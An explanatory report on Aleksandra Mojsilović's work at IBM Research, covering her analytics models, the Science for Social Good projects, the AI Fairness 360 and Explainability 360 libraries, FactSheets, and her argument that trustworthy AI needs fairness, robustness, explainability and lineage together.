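# Aleksandra Mojsilović's work on trustworthy AI and Science for Social Good at IBM Research

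## Mojsilović's career and her posts at IBM and Google

Aleksandra (Saška) Mojsilović is a Serbian-American electrical engineer who worked at IBM Research from 2000 to 2023 and then moved to Google. At IBM she headed a group that studied how to make artificial intelligence trustworthy. She and her colleague Kush Varshney founded IBM Science for Social Good, a programme that paired company scientists and visiting student fellows with non-profits and public agencies. She also argued that trust in AI requires fairness, robustness, explainability and a record of the system's history in combination, and she co-wrote the proposal for FactSheets, documents in which the supplier of an AI service states what the service does and how well it does it. She came to these subjects fairly late, having spent most of her first twenty years in research modelling images and then IBM's customers and staff.

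### From ultrasound scans to sales forecasts

Mojsilović received her doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Belgrade in 1997 and taught there for a year as an assistant professor. Her field was computer vision, the development of programs that recognise or measure what is in a picture. Her page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 1998 article on ultrasound scans of the liver. Some liver diseases spread through the whole organ and look much alike on a scan, so a program has to tell them apart by texture. She and three colleagues used a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse structure and progressively finer detail, so that a program can measure how much of the image's variation lies at each scale.

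In 1998 she moved to Bell Laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey, then the research arm of the telecommunications firm Lucent. There she worked on searching image collections by colour and pattern. She and her co-authors tried to base the search on the rules people use to judge whether two patterns are similar.

In an interview by Mohney in *The Dawn of the Age of Data*, Mojsilović said that after the dot-com boom ended, she talked to some IBM people at a conference who told her they had a group that matched her background. She joined in 2000 and found that "no one cared about computer vision back then", so she took her skills to IBM's mathematics department, which built models to help the company make decisions. The switch was gradual. dblp lists papers by her about images up to 2005, the same year as her first paper with business analytics in its title.

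Business analytics uses a company's records and statistical models to guide its commercial decisions. Firms had begun to collect large numbers of these records in the early 2000s, mostly as structured tables from the software that ran their operations. Mojsilović told Mohney that her department predicted which sales were likely to go through, so that managers could assign sellers to them, and which clients might end their contracts. She acknowledged that the work "might not seem so innovative" now.

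One of her methods was logistic regression, which she and three co-authors applied in 2007 to contracts for outsourced computing. The technique is simple enough to set out in full. The analyst describes each contract by some numbers x₁ to xₙ (say, the client's recent spending and the months left to run), multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

A second formula turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that the client will leave:

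p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

An algorithm searches for the weights, b₀ to bₙ, that make the known outcomes of past contracts as probable as possible. The analyst then applies the same weights to contracts whose outcome is not yet known.

Over the next few years, the models shifted from clients to employees. In 2009 Mojsilović and colleagues used social networks to recommend staff and experts within a company, and in 2012 they published a method for predicting which employees would resign, so that the employer could intervene before they did. By then Varshney had joined. He had finished his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2010. He told Mohney that Mojsilović saw his résumé while he was applying to research laboratories and invited him to an interview. In 2014 Varshney, Mojsilović and four others presented a system that predicted each employee's expertise.

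A model that misjudges an employee can do more harm than one that misjudges a client, which may waste a seller's afternoon. Managers may use the model's output to decide who gets a raise or an assignment, and its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The people who built these systems at IBM went on to study this problem, though Mojsilović does not trace her later interest in fairness to this work in the interview.

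### IBM Fellow and head of AI Foundations

In 2014 IBM made Mojsilović a Fellow, the highest rank that a scientist, engineer or programmer can reach at the company. Thomas Watson Jr., then chief executive, created the rank in 1962, and his successors have usually appointed between four and nine people a year, though there were eleven in 2014. Candidates need a record of exceptional technical work and the promise of more. According to *Meet our team* from Neighborhood Trust, a financial-coaching non-profit that lists her as a board member, IBM appointed her for her technical contributions and their business impact. That must mean mainly her work in analytics, since her first papers on fair and explainable AI did not come out until 2018.

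In her later years at IBM, Mojsilović headed a research group, a post separate from her rank as Fellow. The group's name varies between biographies. The Next Web's *All Articles By Aleksandra Mojsilovic*, which dates from her time at the company, lists her as "Head of AI Foundations". Neighborhood Trust credits her with leading the "AI Science organization". The Org's *Aleksandra Mojsilovic*, an entry in an online staff directory, has "Foundations of Trustworthy Machine Intelligence", and other sources use Trusted AI Foundations and Foundations of Trustworthy AI. IBM may have renamed the group as its interest in trust grew, or the biographers may have used its name loosely. It is hard to tell because most of these pages are undated. This report calls the group AI Foundations, the plainest of the names.

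A *trained model* is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that an algorithm has adjusted to fit examples. The contract model above is small enough that anyone can look at its weights and see, for example, that falling spending raised the estimate. A large neural network has billions of weights, and nobody can find the reason for one of its answers just by reading them.

Business customers usually buy an *AI service*, a function that their software calls over the cloud. The software might send a photograph or a paragraph of text and get back a label or a translation. One service may combine several trained models. The buyer usually can't see the models or the data used to train them, and has to trust the supplier about much of the service.

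*Trustworthy AI* is AI that people have good reason to rely on because it is accurate, fair, robust, explainable and documented. IBM's writers use "trusted AI" interchangeably with it, though strictly the terms differ, since people can misjudge whether a system is trustworthy.

Mojsilović and a large team of colleagues published AI Fairness 360, a free library of code for detecting and reducing bias in models, in 2018. They followed it in 2019 with AI Explainability 360, a similar library of methods for explaining a model's output. In another project, from 2018 and 2019, she and her co-authors had people supply a reason along with the correct answer for each training example, so that the model learned to produce both. This avoids the difficulty of working out a model's reasons from its weights. However, the model learns to give the kind of reason that people gave in the examples, which may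 not describe how it computed the answer.

From 2018 Mojsilović also co-wrote papers outside trustworthy AI, on generative models that propose new molecules, first to fight bacteria and then, in 2020, to act against the virus that causes COVID-19. The name AI Foundations fits this range better than the names containing "trustworthy".

### The move to Google

In 2023, Mojsilović left IBM for Google, where available accounts describe her as a senior director but differ on her unit. Neighborhood Trust lists her as "Senior Director of Research at Google". The Org places her at Google Research, specializing in foundational technologies for trustworthy and beneficial AI, while other profiles place her in Responsible AI. These may describe the same job, since a director of research could direct research on responsible AI.

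If the non-profit's biography and the directory entry conflict, the non-profit's deserves more weight because Mojsilović sits on its board, and board members commonly supply or approve their own biographies. The directory entry also wrongly lists her as still studying for the doctorate she finished in 1997.

Little is public about what she does at Google. As of February 2026, dblp listed no paper of hers later than 2024, and both of her 2024 papers came from her time at IBM. One of them, on auditing artificial data used in place of real records, first circulated in 2023. The lack of newer papers is weak evidence about her current work, though, because dblp covers computer science journals and conferences but not talks, internal reports or product work, and a senior director may well manage research that other people publish.

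### *Alignment Studio* and IBM's work after 2023

The other 2024 paper, *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), describes tools that a company can use to adapt a large language model, a trained model that produces text, to the company's own rules. A note on the first page lists all nineteen authors, including Mojsilović, at IBM Research, although the manuscript is dated 8 March 2024, some months after she had left.

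The note does not mean that she was still at IBM, since it covers nineteen people in one short sentence and researchers often give the employer for whom they did the work. The team was still working in December 2023 or later, because one of the models it used to generate training data, Mixtral-8×7B, was released that month. The author list does not show which part of the paper Mojsilović contributed or when she did the work.

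The paper presents the last new IBM project to carry her name. Companies that build language models already tune them against harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as hateful or toxic language, a process developers call alignment. Achintalwar and colleagues object that this tuning can never cover what a particular user needs and sometimes interferes with those needs. A hospital does not want a model to treat the names of body parts as profanity, and a bank may not want its chatbot to mention competitors.

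Their running example is an assistant for IBM employees that must follow the company's business conduct guidelines, a 46-page document with 306 enforceable policies. Training a model on the raw text would teach it the guidelines' vocabulary but not how to apply them, so the first component of the system, Framers, turns the document into exercises. The team drew 78 examples from the guidelines and had other language models generate about 100,000 more in the same style. After discarding malformed examples and setting some aside for testing, the team had about 76,000 left for training. The team also wrote short stories about employees who follow a policy, break it, or do something that cannot be judged without more facts, and used language models to generate more of these.

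The paper acknowledges that having many examples does not guarantee that they cover every part of the rules. Its remedy is an ontology, a structured map of the concepts in the document and the relations between them, which records, for instance, what counts as a competitor or a government entity. Every term on the map should appear in the training examples at least once.

The second component, Instructors, trains the model. Because policies can conflict, it can learn a separate scoring model for each value, and developers then decide how much each score counts. The third, Auditors, tests the result. People write questions meant to make the model fail and put them to both the adapted model and one that wasn't trained on the guidelines. If both answer well, the question was too easy to be informative. If only the adapted model follows the policy, the training worked. If the unadapted model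 gives the better answer, the suspected cause is poor training data or a conflict between values.

The design assumes that the organisation has already debated and adopted its rules. It helps a company enforce them but does not assess whether they are good, so a chatbot can follow its owner's rules exactly and still treat people unfairly if the rules are unfair. The researchers write in a footnote that they may not agree with every local rule they use as an example, one of which is a Chinese requirement that generated content reflect core socialist values. AI Fairness 360, by contrast, came with measures of bias that any developer could apply.

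Varshney, the last author of *Alignment Studio*, is now one of the two main voices for this work at IBM. According to his curriculum vitae, he became a senior manager in July 2023 and an IBM Fellow in April 2024 (Varshney 2026). The first promotion came in the year Mojsilović left, but that does not show that he succeeded her. The research has continued. In July 2026 Varshney and twelve co-authors, three of them also from the *Alignment Studio* team, presented AI Steerability 360, a toolkit for steering the behaviour of language models. Its name continues the series that began with AI Fairness 360.

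Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, also speaks for the company, more on ethics and policy than on toolkits. In 2019 she, Varshney and seven colleagues published a method for teaching ethical values to AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

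## The Science for Social Good programme

IBM Science for Social Good grew out of charitable work that its two founders, Mojsilović and Varshney, were already doing. In October 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Mojsilović led the creation of the Ebola Open Data Jam, where volunteers found and classified public data about the outbreak. According to IBM Research, they shared the results on EbolaData.org so that governments, aid agencies and researchers could use the data for free. Varshney had been volunteering since 2013 with DataKind, a non-profit that lends data scientists to charities. One of his projects there helped GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in very poor villages in Kenya and Uganda, decide where to go first. His team trained a program to estimate from satellite images how many of a village's roofs were thatch and how many were metal, since poorer households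 tend to have thatch.

The programme started in stages, so sources give different dates for it. Varshney says he was its co-director from 2015. IBM announced the first fellowships in January 2016, under the name Social Good Fellowship Program, and ran a pilot that summer. IBM publicly launched the programme as Science for Social Good on 7 June 2017.

### How a project worked

The founders looked for partners among non-profits, public agencies and social enterprises. Varshney told Mohney that they started with the partner's problem and only then asked whether any data could help. IBM and the partner obtained and prepared the data, set objectives and agreed on what the project should deliver. A graduate student then joined for 12 weeks, mentored by one or more IBM scientists. IBM also offered one-year postdoctoral fellowships.

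All six pilot projects led to published papers. Five appeared in one issue of IBM's research journal in late 2017, and the sixth, on the Zika virus, came out in 2019. Twelve weeks is long enough to build a model and test it on past data, but rarely enough for a charity to start using it and find out whether it helps anyone.

In her post for the launch, Mojsilović (2017), in *Science for Social Good*, recalled that she had not known whether charities or students would be interested in the pilot. More than 300 students applied in less than a month, and her team interviewed 150 organisations. Thirty-six IBM researchers volunteered their time on the six projects. IBM planned 12 projects for the following year, according to Philanthropy New York's *IBM Turns to Artificial Intelligence to Solve Poverty, Hunger, and Illiteracy* (2017). By 2019 the programme had hosted 36 fellows, as Varshney and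 Mojsilović (2019), in *Open Platforms for Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, reported. (It is a coincidence that this matches the number of volunteers in the pilot.)

### Zika in wild primates

Zika spreads mainly through mosquitoes, and an infection in pregnancy can damage the baby's brain. In Africa the virus also circulates among wild monkeys. If it began circulating among American monkeys too, mosquitoes could keep carrying it back to people after an epidemic had ended. *Confronting data sparsity to identify potential sources of Zika virus spillover infection* (Han, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) aimed to predict which species could host the virus, so that health agencies would know which animals to test. Barbara Han, the lead author, is an ecologist at the Cary Institute, a non-profit centre for environmental research. Mojsilović helped to conceive and design the study.

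The team had little data. Its dataset covered 33 traits, such as body mass and the time between births, for 364 primate species, and about a third of the species lacked a value for at least one trait. Only 18 species had tested positive for any of six related mosquito-borne viruses, and only two of those species had tested positive for Zika.

The researchers used multiple imputation to fill the gaps. An algorithm predicts each missing value from the species' other traits and repeats the process until the filled-in values stabilize. The team made ten completed tables this way and trained a model on each to predict all six viruses at once. Because the viruses are related, knowledge of yellow fever hosts, for instance, can help make up for the lack of known Zika hosts. A species' risk score is the average of the ten models' predictions.

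The team then tested the method by hiding a tenth of the species at a time, training on the rest and scoring the hidden ones. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.82, which means the model has about an 82% chance of scoring a randomly chosen known carrier higher than a randomly chosen other species. Han and colleagues call this "82% accuracy", which is misleading because accuracy normally means the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. Five of the 18 known carriers received low scores, probably because much of the data about some of them was missing.

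Six American species ranked in the top tenth worldwide, led by the tufted capuchin, and none of them had tested positive for Zika. Some live close to people, and people also keep capuchins as pets. The ranking is relative, so a species could reach the 85th percentile with a predicted probability of carrying the virus of about 0.23.

The team had a working model within six weeks, according to the Cary Institute, and put an interactive risk map online. The institute was also encouraged by the separate discovery of two infected primate species in Brazil. These were probably the capuchins and marmosets described in the 2019 review *Sylvatic cycles of arboviruses in non-human primates*. Neither is among the model's six species, though the capuchin is closely related to the tufted capuchin, which is. Scientists suspected that the infected animals had caught the virus from people.

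Later surveys found little sign that Zika had become established in wild animals. *Survey on Non-Human Primates and Mosquitoes Does not Provide Evidences of Spillover/Spillback* (de Abreu, Ferreira-de-Brito and colleagues, 2020) found no evidence that the virus was passing between people and wild primates in south-east Brazil. *Lack of serological and molecular evidences of Zika virus circulation* found no active infection in 100 primates from three Brazilian states. These results do not refute the model, which predicts which species could host the virus, not which already do. But they leave its predictions for the Americas unconfirmed. The Cary Institute's accounts of the project also do not name any health agency that used the map to decide which animals to test.

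### The WageGoal app

In the summer of 2017, IBM worked with Neighborhood Trust, a financial-coaching non-profit, on WageGoal, an app that helped low-paid workers manage their cash. Mojsilović later sat on the non-profit's board but is not an author of the paper about the project, *Financial Forecasting and Analysis for Low-Wage Workers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The researchers tried to predict a user's bank balance for each of the next 31 days. An early warning can save a poor household money, since the average purchase that triggered an overdraft fee in the United States was $24 and the typical fee was $35.

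Their data covered 52 accounts belonging to 19 users over about a year. They trained their methods on the first nine months and tested them on the last three. One method was adapted from the app's existing forecast. It takes the past three months of transactions and removes the regular ones, such as wages and bills, along with the largest tenth of the rest. It then averages what remains into a daily spending figure and adds the regular payments back on the days they are expected.

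The new method looks for similar stretches of history. It takes the user's balance over the past 31 days and searches all users' records for periods that looked much the same. It stretches or squeezes these so that the paydays line up. It then looks for the weights, β₀ to βₘ, with which the matched periods, f₁ to fₘ, best reproduce the user's recent balance y:

y ≈ β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₘfₘ

The method forecasts the next day by applying the same weights to the values that followed each matched period, and it repeats this one day at a time. The fitting procedure penalises matches whose next-day values are out of line with the others, so that one person's unusual expense, such as a car repair, does not carry over into another person's forecast.

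For accounts that received wages, the most accurate method was a hybrid that used the daily average for the first three days and matching after that. The researchers rescaled every account so that its balance had a standard deviation of 10. On that scale, the hybrid's average error was 6.8, compared with 11.4 for the daily average alone and 7.9 for ARMA, a standard statistical method for forecasting a series from its own past. The hybrid's advantage over ARMA was larger when an account went below zero, with errors of 5.1 and 7.0. Matching did badly for accounts without wages, so the hybrid used the daily average instead and was slightly less accurate than ARMA.

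This is a useful improvement in the accounts that matter most, but it comes from 25 test periods and very few people. On a larger set of Czech bank records from the 1990s, matching again beat ARMA, by 7.0 to 8.0, although those customers were not specifically low-paid.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their system would replace the app's existing models and that Neighborhood Trust could track the results. In *AI-based financial advisor for low-wage workers* (2017), IBM quoted Kryn Anderson of Neighborhood Trust, a co-author of the paper, as saying that the project had given the non-profit tools to make its advice more targeted and timely. Neither source reports what happened to users afterwards. Neighborhood Trust's *WageGoal Featured in Aspen EPIC Issue Brief* described some users who felt more confident about their money and had moved bills off their credit cards, but IBM's team was still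 working on the project at the time. A more recent company profile, Built In's *Neighborhood Trust Financial Partners*, mentions other products but not WageGoal. This is only weak evidence that the app has been discontinued, since the profile may not list every product.

### Mobile loans in East Africa

Lenders in East Africa use algorithms to approve small mobile-phone loans based on how applicants use their phones. A lender that expands into another country has no repayment records there. It can train a model on its existing customers, but the new ones may, for example, be younger or use their phones differently. In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to apply the model in the new country without treating people unfairly because of their age or gender. Amanda Coston, then a doctoral student, worked on the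 project at IBM in the summer of 2018. Mojsilović did not co-author the paper.

The usual remedy for a change of customers is to give each old customer, with features x, a weight:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Here p(x) is how common such people are in the old market, and q(x) is how common they are in the new one. Old customers who resemble the new ones then count more in training. The method assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to repay in both countries, which may be false if, for example, one country has a drought.

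The researchers also adjusted these weights for fairness. They wanted different groups to receive similar average scores, which is one of several ways to define fairness. A lender may know its customers' age or gender in only one of the two markets. If it knows them only in the old market, the method keeps the weights as close as possible to w(x) while bringing the groups' weighted repayment rates closer together. If it knows them only in the new market, the method trains a model, measures the gaps between the groups' average scores there, adjusts the weights to shrink the gaps, and trains again. The lender chooses how much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps.

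Coston and colleagues tested this on data modelled on the records of a commercial lender in Africa and on a health survey from the United States. Moving a model to a new population sometimes made it less fair and sometimes fairer, and their methods improved fairness in either case. A patent application on USPTO.report covers the method for lenders that know age and gender only in the new market, but it does not show that any lender used the method.

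### Mojsilović's case for "giving back"

Mojsilović argued in her launch post that donations and short-term projects do not always make a lasting difference, and described the programme as a new model of "giving back — with science". IBM Research had 3,000 scientists in 12 laboratories, and she believed no organisation was better equipped for the task. She told Mohney that asking people to volunteer a little of their time was no way to solve the world's problems, though the pilot had relied on volunteers.

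She also thought the work was good for science, because charities bring poorly defined problems that cut across disciplines and push researchers towards new methods. Her example was the opioid crisis. To find out whether different prescribing rules would save lives, researchers need to estimate the effect of a change that nobody has yet made. She considered the algorithms for this much less developed than those for recognising images.

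Mojsilović did not want to say that IBM was solving these problems. She hoped that somebody else would pick up a proof of concept or feel inspired to try something similar, but that leaves the expensive work to others. She acknowledged to Mohney that an algorithm may cost little to create, while deploying, expanding and supporting it take "massive investments". She did not think that "we have completely figured out what is the right business model" for this. After the student has gone back to university, an app like WageGoal still needs somebody to run its forecasts every day and repair them when they break.

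### The proposal for open platforms

Varshney and Mojsilović addressed this problem in their 2019 paper on the movement to use AI for social good. They judged that, arguably, no project had achieved "a truly measurable and lasting impact", and they made no exception for their own programme. Nearly all the projects had been small and custom-made, so each new one started almost from nothing, and charities had to install, monitor and maintain the results, often without the necessary skills.

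The two proposed that charities with similar needs share a platform instead. Developers would build the core functions once and keep improving them, and each charity would train the system on its own data and run it in the cloud. The two described three needs that recurred in their projects.

Several organisations had more reports than their staff could read. The International Accountability Project wanted to warn communities about planned dams, power plants and other developments, and its analysts were sorting news articles by hand. ACAPS, which summarises information about humanitarian crises, needed similar software to sort documents by topic and pick out places and dates. The United Nations Development Programme wanted to match sentences in national plans to the UN's development goals.

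Other charities wanted to know what help to offer a particular person next. CityLink Center in Cincinnati provides counselling and classes to people in poverty, and IBM was analysing its records to learn which services led to which improvements. The paper also puts WageGoal and a food charity in Brooklyn in this group.

The remaining need was to distribute money or goods without bias, as in the East African loans. Varshney and Mojsilović included a warning from Varshney's work for GiveDirectly. When his team re-examined the first pilot, it found that the program's estimates were biased because the program had wrongly considered buildings other than a family's main house.

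They wanted three kinds of organisation to build the platforms together. Charities would explain what they needed, AI companies would supply the engineers, and foundations would pay for shared tools as well as for individual charities' programmes. They also wanted the software to be open so that volunteers could add to it. The Computing Community Consortium (2019) gave the paper a prize for the best paper on opportunities in AI.

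The verdict on impact deserves some weight because it counts against its authors' own work, but they did not survey past projects to support it. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, were more positive. They collected 1,176 papers from 2008 to 2019 and described several projects as successful, including one that guided a city's replacement of water pipes and another that helped protect wildlife from poachers. They also acknowledged that much of the research had not yet had a tangible effect. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a project can succeed for a year or two and then lapse. It is not known how many of these projects are still in use in 2026.

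In January 2019, before the paper appeared, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth announced funding for DataKind to move from single projects to platforms. IBM pursued the idea too, since Varshney lists three students who worked on "AI Platforms for the Bottom of the Pyramid" in the summer of 2020. It is unclear whether either effort produced a platform that charities now share.

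IBM's AI Fairness 360 library comes closest to being a shared tool for addressing biased decisions. IBM and Ramona Technologies, a non-profit that helps job seekers in Latin America, plan to use it to flag possible bias in job advertisements. This is the kind of reuse Varshney and Mojsilović had in mind. But the library is only a component, so a charity still needs programmers to build something with it.

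### The programme's last years

Varshney and Mojsilović announced a new set of projects on 23 July 2019, according to an index of posts by IBM Research. Similar work continued until at least 2021, when three of the students Varshney lists studied how to allocate help with food, money and housing. In 2022 he received an award for projects with Neighborhood Trust and a diaper bank in Washington. By the summer of 2023 all the students on his list were working on language models and other generative AI.

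The programme probably closed or lapsed around 2023. Varshney gives that year as the last of his co-directorship, although he stayed at IBM, and Mojsilović left for Google the same year. However, there is no known announcement of a closure, and IBM could have handed the programme to someone else. IBM now runs a philanthropic programme called the Impact Accelerator, which develops technology with non-profits and governments, but IBM's description of it does not mention Science for Social Good.

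## The argument that trust in AI needs several properties at once

In an August 2018 post for IBM, written while she was running the social good programme, Mojsilović described people's trust in AI as resting on four pillars: fairness, robustness, explainability and lineage. VentureBeat quoted the post at length. A fair system does not treat some groups worse than others because of biased data or algorithms. A robust system withstands attempts to manipulate it, and an explainable one gives outputs that people can understand. Lineage is the record of how developers built, trained, tested, deployed and changed the system.

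Mojsilović wrote that "trust can't be built on one pillar alone". People will not trust a fair system that an attacker can easily deceive, or a secure one whose output they cannot understand. She added that suppliers must be able to measure and report how well a system does on each of these properties, which was the purpose of FactSheets.

*We need to build AI systems we can trust*, an opinion piece published by The Next Web in October 2018, makes much the same case, but its fourth item is safety rather than lineage. Mojsilović has an author page on the site and probably wrote the piece, since the writer is a researcher at a technology company and a passage about trusting car brakes and eye surgery appears almost word for word in a paper she co-wrote. The writer complains that developers judge AI mostly by measures such as accuracy and cost, and suggests designing systems to call in a person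 when they meet a completely new situation.

### What the pillars mean in technical terms

The paper with the matching passage, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, gives the pillars a more technical meaning. It starts with ordinary performance. A developer chooses a loss function ℓ, which sets a penalty for each wrong output. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a model f is its average penalty over all the cases it could meet, where x is the input and y the right answer:

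R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can know this average exactly, so developers estimate it from a sample of cases with known answers. There is no standard way to choose the loss function or the sample, and a supplier may choose conditions that make its service look better than it is.

The estimate can also mislead if the sample does not resemble the cases the model is used on, a problem called *dataset shift*. The mobile lenders in East Africa faced it when they expanded into a new country. Arnold and colleagues describe unfairness as a similar mismatch, between the training data and the data that a fairer world would produce. In practice, they want some measure of risk to be about equal for groups that differ in, say, race, gender or caste.

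Explainability helps people find such mismatches. Someone who can read a model's rules may notice that it relies on a quirk of the training data. But there is no satisfactory way to measure how interpretable a model is, and Arnold and colleagues accept that there may never be one.

In her post, Mojsilović used "robustness" to mean resistance to attack. An attacker can make a model give a wrong answer by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. Attackers can also plant misleading examples in the training data, or send a service many queries and work out confidential information from its answers.

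Lineage lets people check a system after the event. An auditor should be able to find out which version of a service was running on a given date, what data and settings its developers had used, and when and why they retrained it. If a lender turns someone down in March and replaces its model in April, it should still be able to reproduce the March decision. It is hard to verify a supplier's claims about fairness or security without a complete record, although the record itself does not improve either.

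### AI Fairness 360 and a worked example

Mojsilović's group turned some of the pillars into software. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version of the group's fairness library, which had 71 measures of bias and accuracy and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Some change the training data, some change how the model learns, and others change its predictions afterwards. Developers can use the last kind even on a model whose workings they cannot see.

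Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for a loan, and the lender approves 30 of the women and 50 of the men. The *disparate impact ratio* is the women's approval rate divided by the men's:

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. This lender's ratio is below 0.8, and a model trained on its decisions would probably learn to repeat them.

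*Reweighing*, one of the nine algorithms, changes how much each past decision counts in training. It compares the number of people in each combination of gender and outcome with the number there would be if the two were unrelated. The lender approved 80 of 200 applicants, or 40%, so at that rate it would have approved 40 of the 100 women. It approved only 30, so each approved woman counts as 40/30, or about 1.33.

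| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved women | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Refused women | 70 | 60 | 0.86 |
| Approved men | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Refused men | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |

With these weights, the 30 approved women count as 40 and the 70 refused women as 60, which gives an approval rate of 40%. The men's rate is also 40%, so the ratio rises to 1. The mobile loans project used weights in a similar way.

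Reweighing balances the training data, but the new model may still approve fewer women if it relies on something that differs between the sexes, such as years in continuous employment. The calculation also doesn't show why the lender originally approved fewer women. The 0.8 rule is a crude target too, because the lender could meet it by approving ten more women or by refusing 13 more men without helping any woman. Arnold and colleagues warn that no such threshold applies in every context.

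Bellamy and colleagues tested the algorithms on public data about income, credit and reoffending, randomly splitting each dataset into training and test sets 25 times. On the income data, reweighing made predictions fairer with little loss of accuracy. Another method, which changes the model's least certain predictions to favour the disadvantaged group over the advantaged one, also made them fairer but reduced accuracy much more. Results were much less certain on the smallest dataset, which had only 1,000 credit records, so a lender with few customers can be less confident that a method will work.

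Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called AI Fairness 360 the most comprehensive of nine open-source fairness packages. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that it is often praised for its breadth. But that breadth can be a burden. An early design for the library's web demonstration required people to choose a dataset, the groups to compare and a measure of bias, which overwhelmed even those who knew AI. The team reduced the first step to a choice among three datasets.

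The companion library for explainability began with eight methods. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) matches them to the needs of different people. A loan officer can check an approval against similar past applicants. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, while a bank executive may want a simpler model that imitates the whole system. By September 2021 the library had ten methods and about 26,000 downloads, according to *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021). The same paper describes a chip manufacturer that used one of the methods to find which conditions affected quality. After an engineer controlled some of those conditions more tightly, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

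### Conflicts within and between the pillars

Mojsilović wanted developers to strengthen all the pillars together, but this is not always possible. Even two definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose the lender could predict perfectly who would repay, and that 30 of the women and 50 of the men would. If it lends to exactly these people, everyone who would repay gets a loan, which satisfies one definition of fairness. But the approval rates are 30% and 50%, which violates another definition that requires them to be equal. To bring both rates to 40%, the lender would have to refuse ten men who would repay and lend to ten women who would not.

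The conflict does not depend on perfect prediction. Say that a share r of a group would repay, and that the lender approves a share t of those people and a share f of the rest. The group's approval rate is then

a = rt + (1 − r)f = f + r(t − f)

Two groups may differ in the share of people who would repay a loan. If a model approves the same fraction of repayers in both groups, and the same fraction of non-repayers, the groups' overall approval rates can be equal only when repayers and non-repayers are equally likely to be approved, which makes the model useless for deciding who should get a loan.

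Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2019), in *Think Your Artificial Intelligence Software Is Fair?*, an article for software engineers that Mojsilović co-wrote, give the example of software that courts in the United States have used to predict which defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that one such program wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the program's maker, defended it with a different measure of fairness, and the dispute was mainly about which measure was right.

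The IBM researchers reply that no single measure suits every situation, so the library offers many and lets users choose. They add that a fair decision also depends on its context and on how people resolve conflicts between stakeholders. This is reasonable, but in practice it leaves much of the choice to developers and their clients rather than to the people whose loans or freedom are at stake. IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI* acknowledges that every pillar has several possible measures, "each with differing policy consequences".

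Making a model easier to explain can make it less accurate, though sometimes not by much. In a contest run by FICO, a credit-scoring company, IBM's researchers used just two rules, with three conditions each, to predict whether borrowers would repay. Their model was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. It won first place for how well and how quickly data scientists could predict its output from the explanations. Over a million applications, the two-point difference in accuracy would mean about 20,000 more mistakes.

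The pillars can also conflict with each other. An attacker may learn something useful about the model from a detailed explanation, and a full record of the model's lineage may expose trade secrets. Arnold and colleagues would let the supplier of a fraud-detection service withhold the details of its algorithm if it names the general type of algorithm and gives sample outputs with explanations.

These conflicts do not refute Mojsilović's argument if each pillar only has to be strong enough, rather than as strong as possible. But then somebody has to decide how strong is enough. Arnold and colleagues leave this largely to context and accept that accuracy alone may suffice in some areas. Their claim is therefore weaker than the one in her post, but more plausible, because a film recommendation does not need the same safeguards as a prison sentence.

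### Trust and good reasons for it

Taken literally, Mojsilović's argument is a prediction about how people behave, and there is little evidence for it. VentureBeat cited a survey in which 41.5% of respondents could not name an AI system they trusted, but that figure doesn't show which property they found lacking. One of Arnold and colleagues' own examples is evidence against the argument. Airline passengers trust an autopilot that few of them could explain, because it very rarely fails and experts have tested it.

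The argument is more convincing as a claim about which systems deserve trust than as a claim about which systems people trust. A woman has good reason to distrust a model that discriminates against her, however secure it is. She may trust it anyway if she does not know about the discrimination.

Explanations can widen this gap between the trust people place in a system and the trust it deserves. Arya and colleagues describe a company whose program for sorting customer complaints was almost 95% accurate. Its staff distrusted the program because they could not see why it made mistakes. With IBM's method, experts found about 80% of the explanations for its errors reasonable, compared with 40% before. They felt that this helped to build trust, although the explanations did not make the program more accurate.

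Hasselbalch and Søe, writing for the website DataEthics, are suspicious of any appeal to trust. "Trust is profit", they write, and it leads society to accept without question what businesses and states do behind the scenes. The IBM researchers have a partial answer. In 2019 they wrote that explanations were key to "fostering trust and confidence" in AI. In 2021 they repeated the sentence almost unchanged, but wrote of "calibrating appropriate trust". On this view, a good explanation should lower people's trust when it exposes a fault.

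Varshney's 2021 slides, published by IBM Research, compare the pillars with what scholars say makes people or organisations trustworthy. Varshney pairs competence with accuracy, for example, and understandability with explainability. The scholars also include benevolence, or a wish to serve other people's interests, which Varshney pairs with social good. None of the four pillars covers benevolence, since a system could be fair, robust, explainable and well documented but still serve only its owner.

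### From four pillars to five

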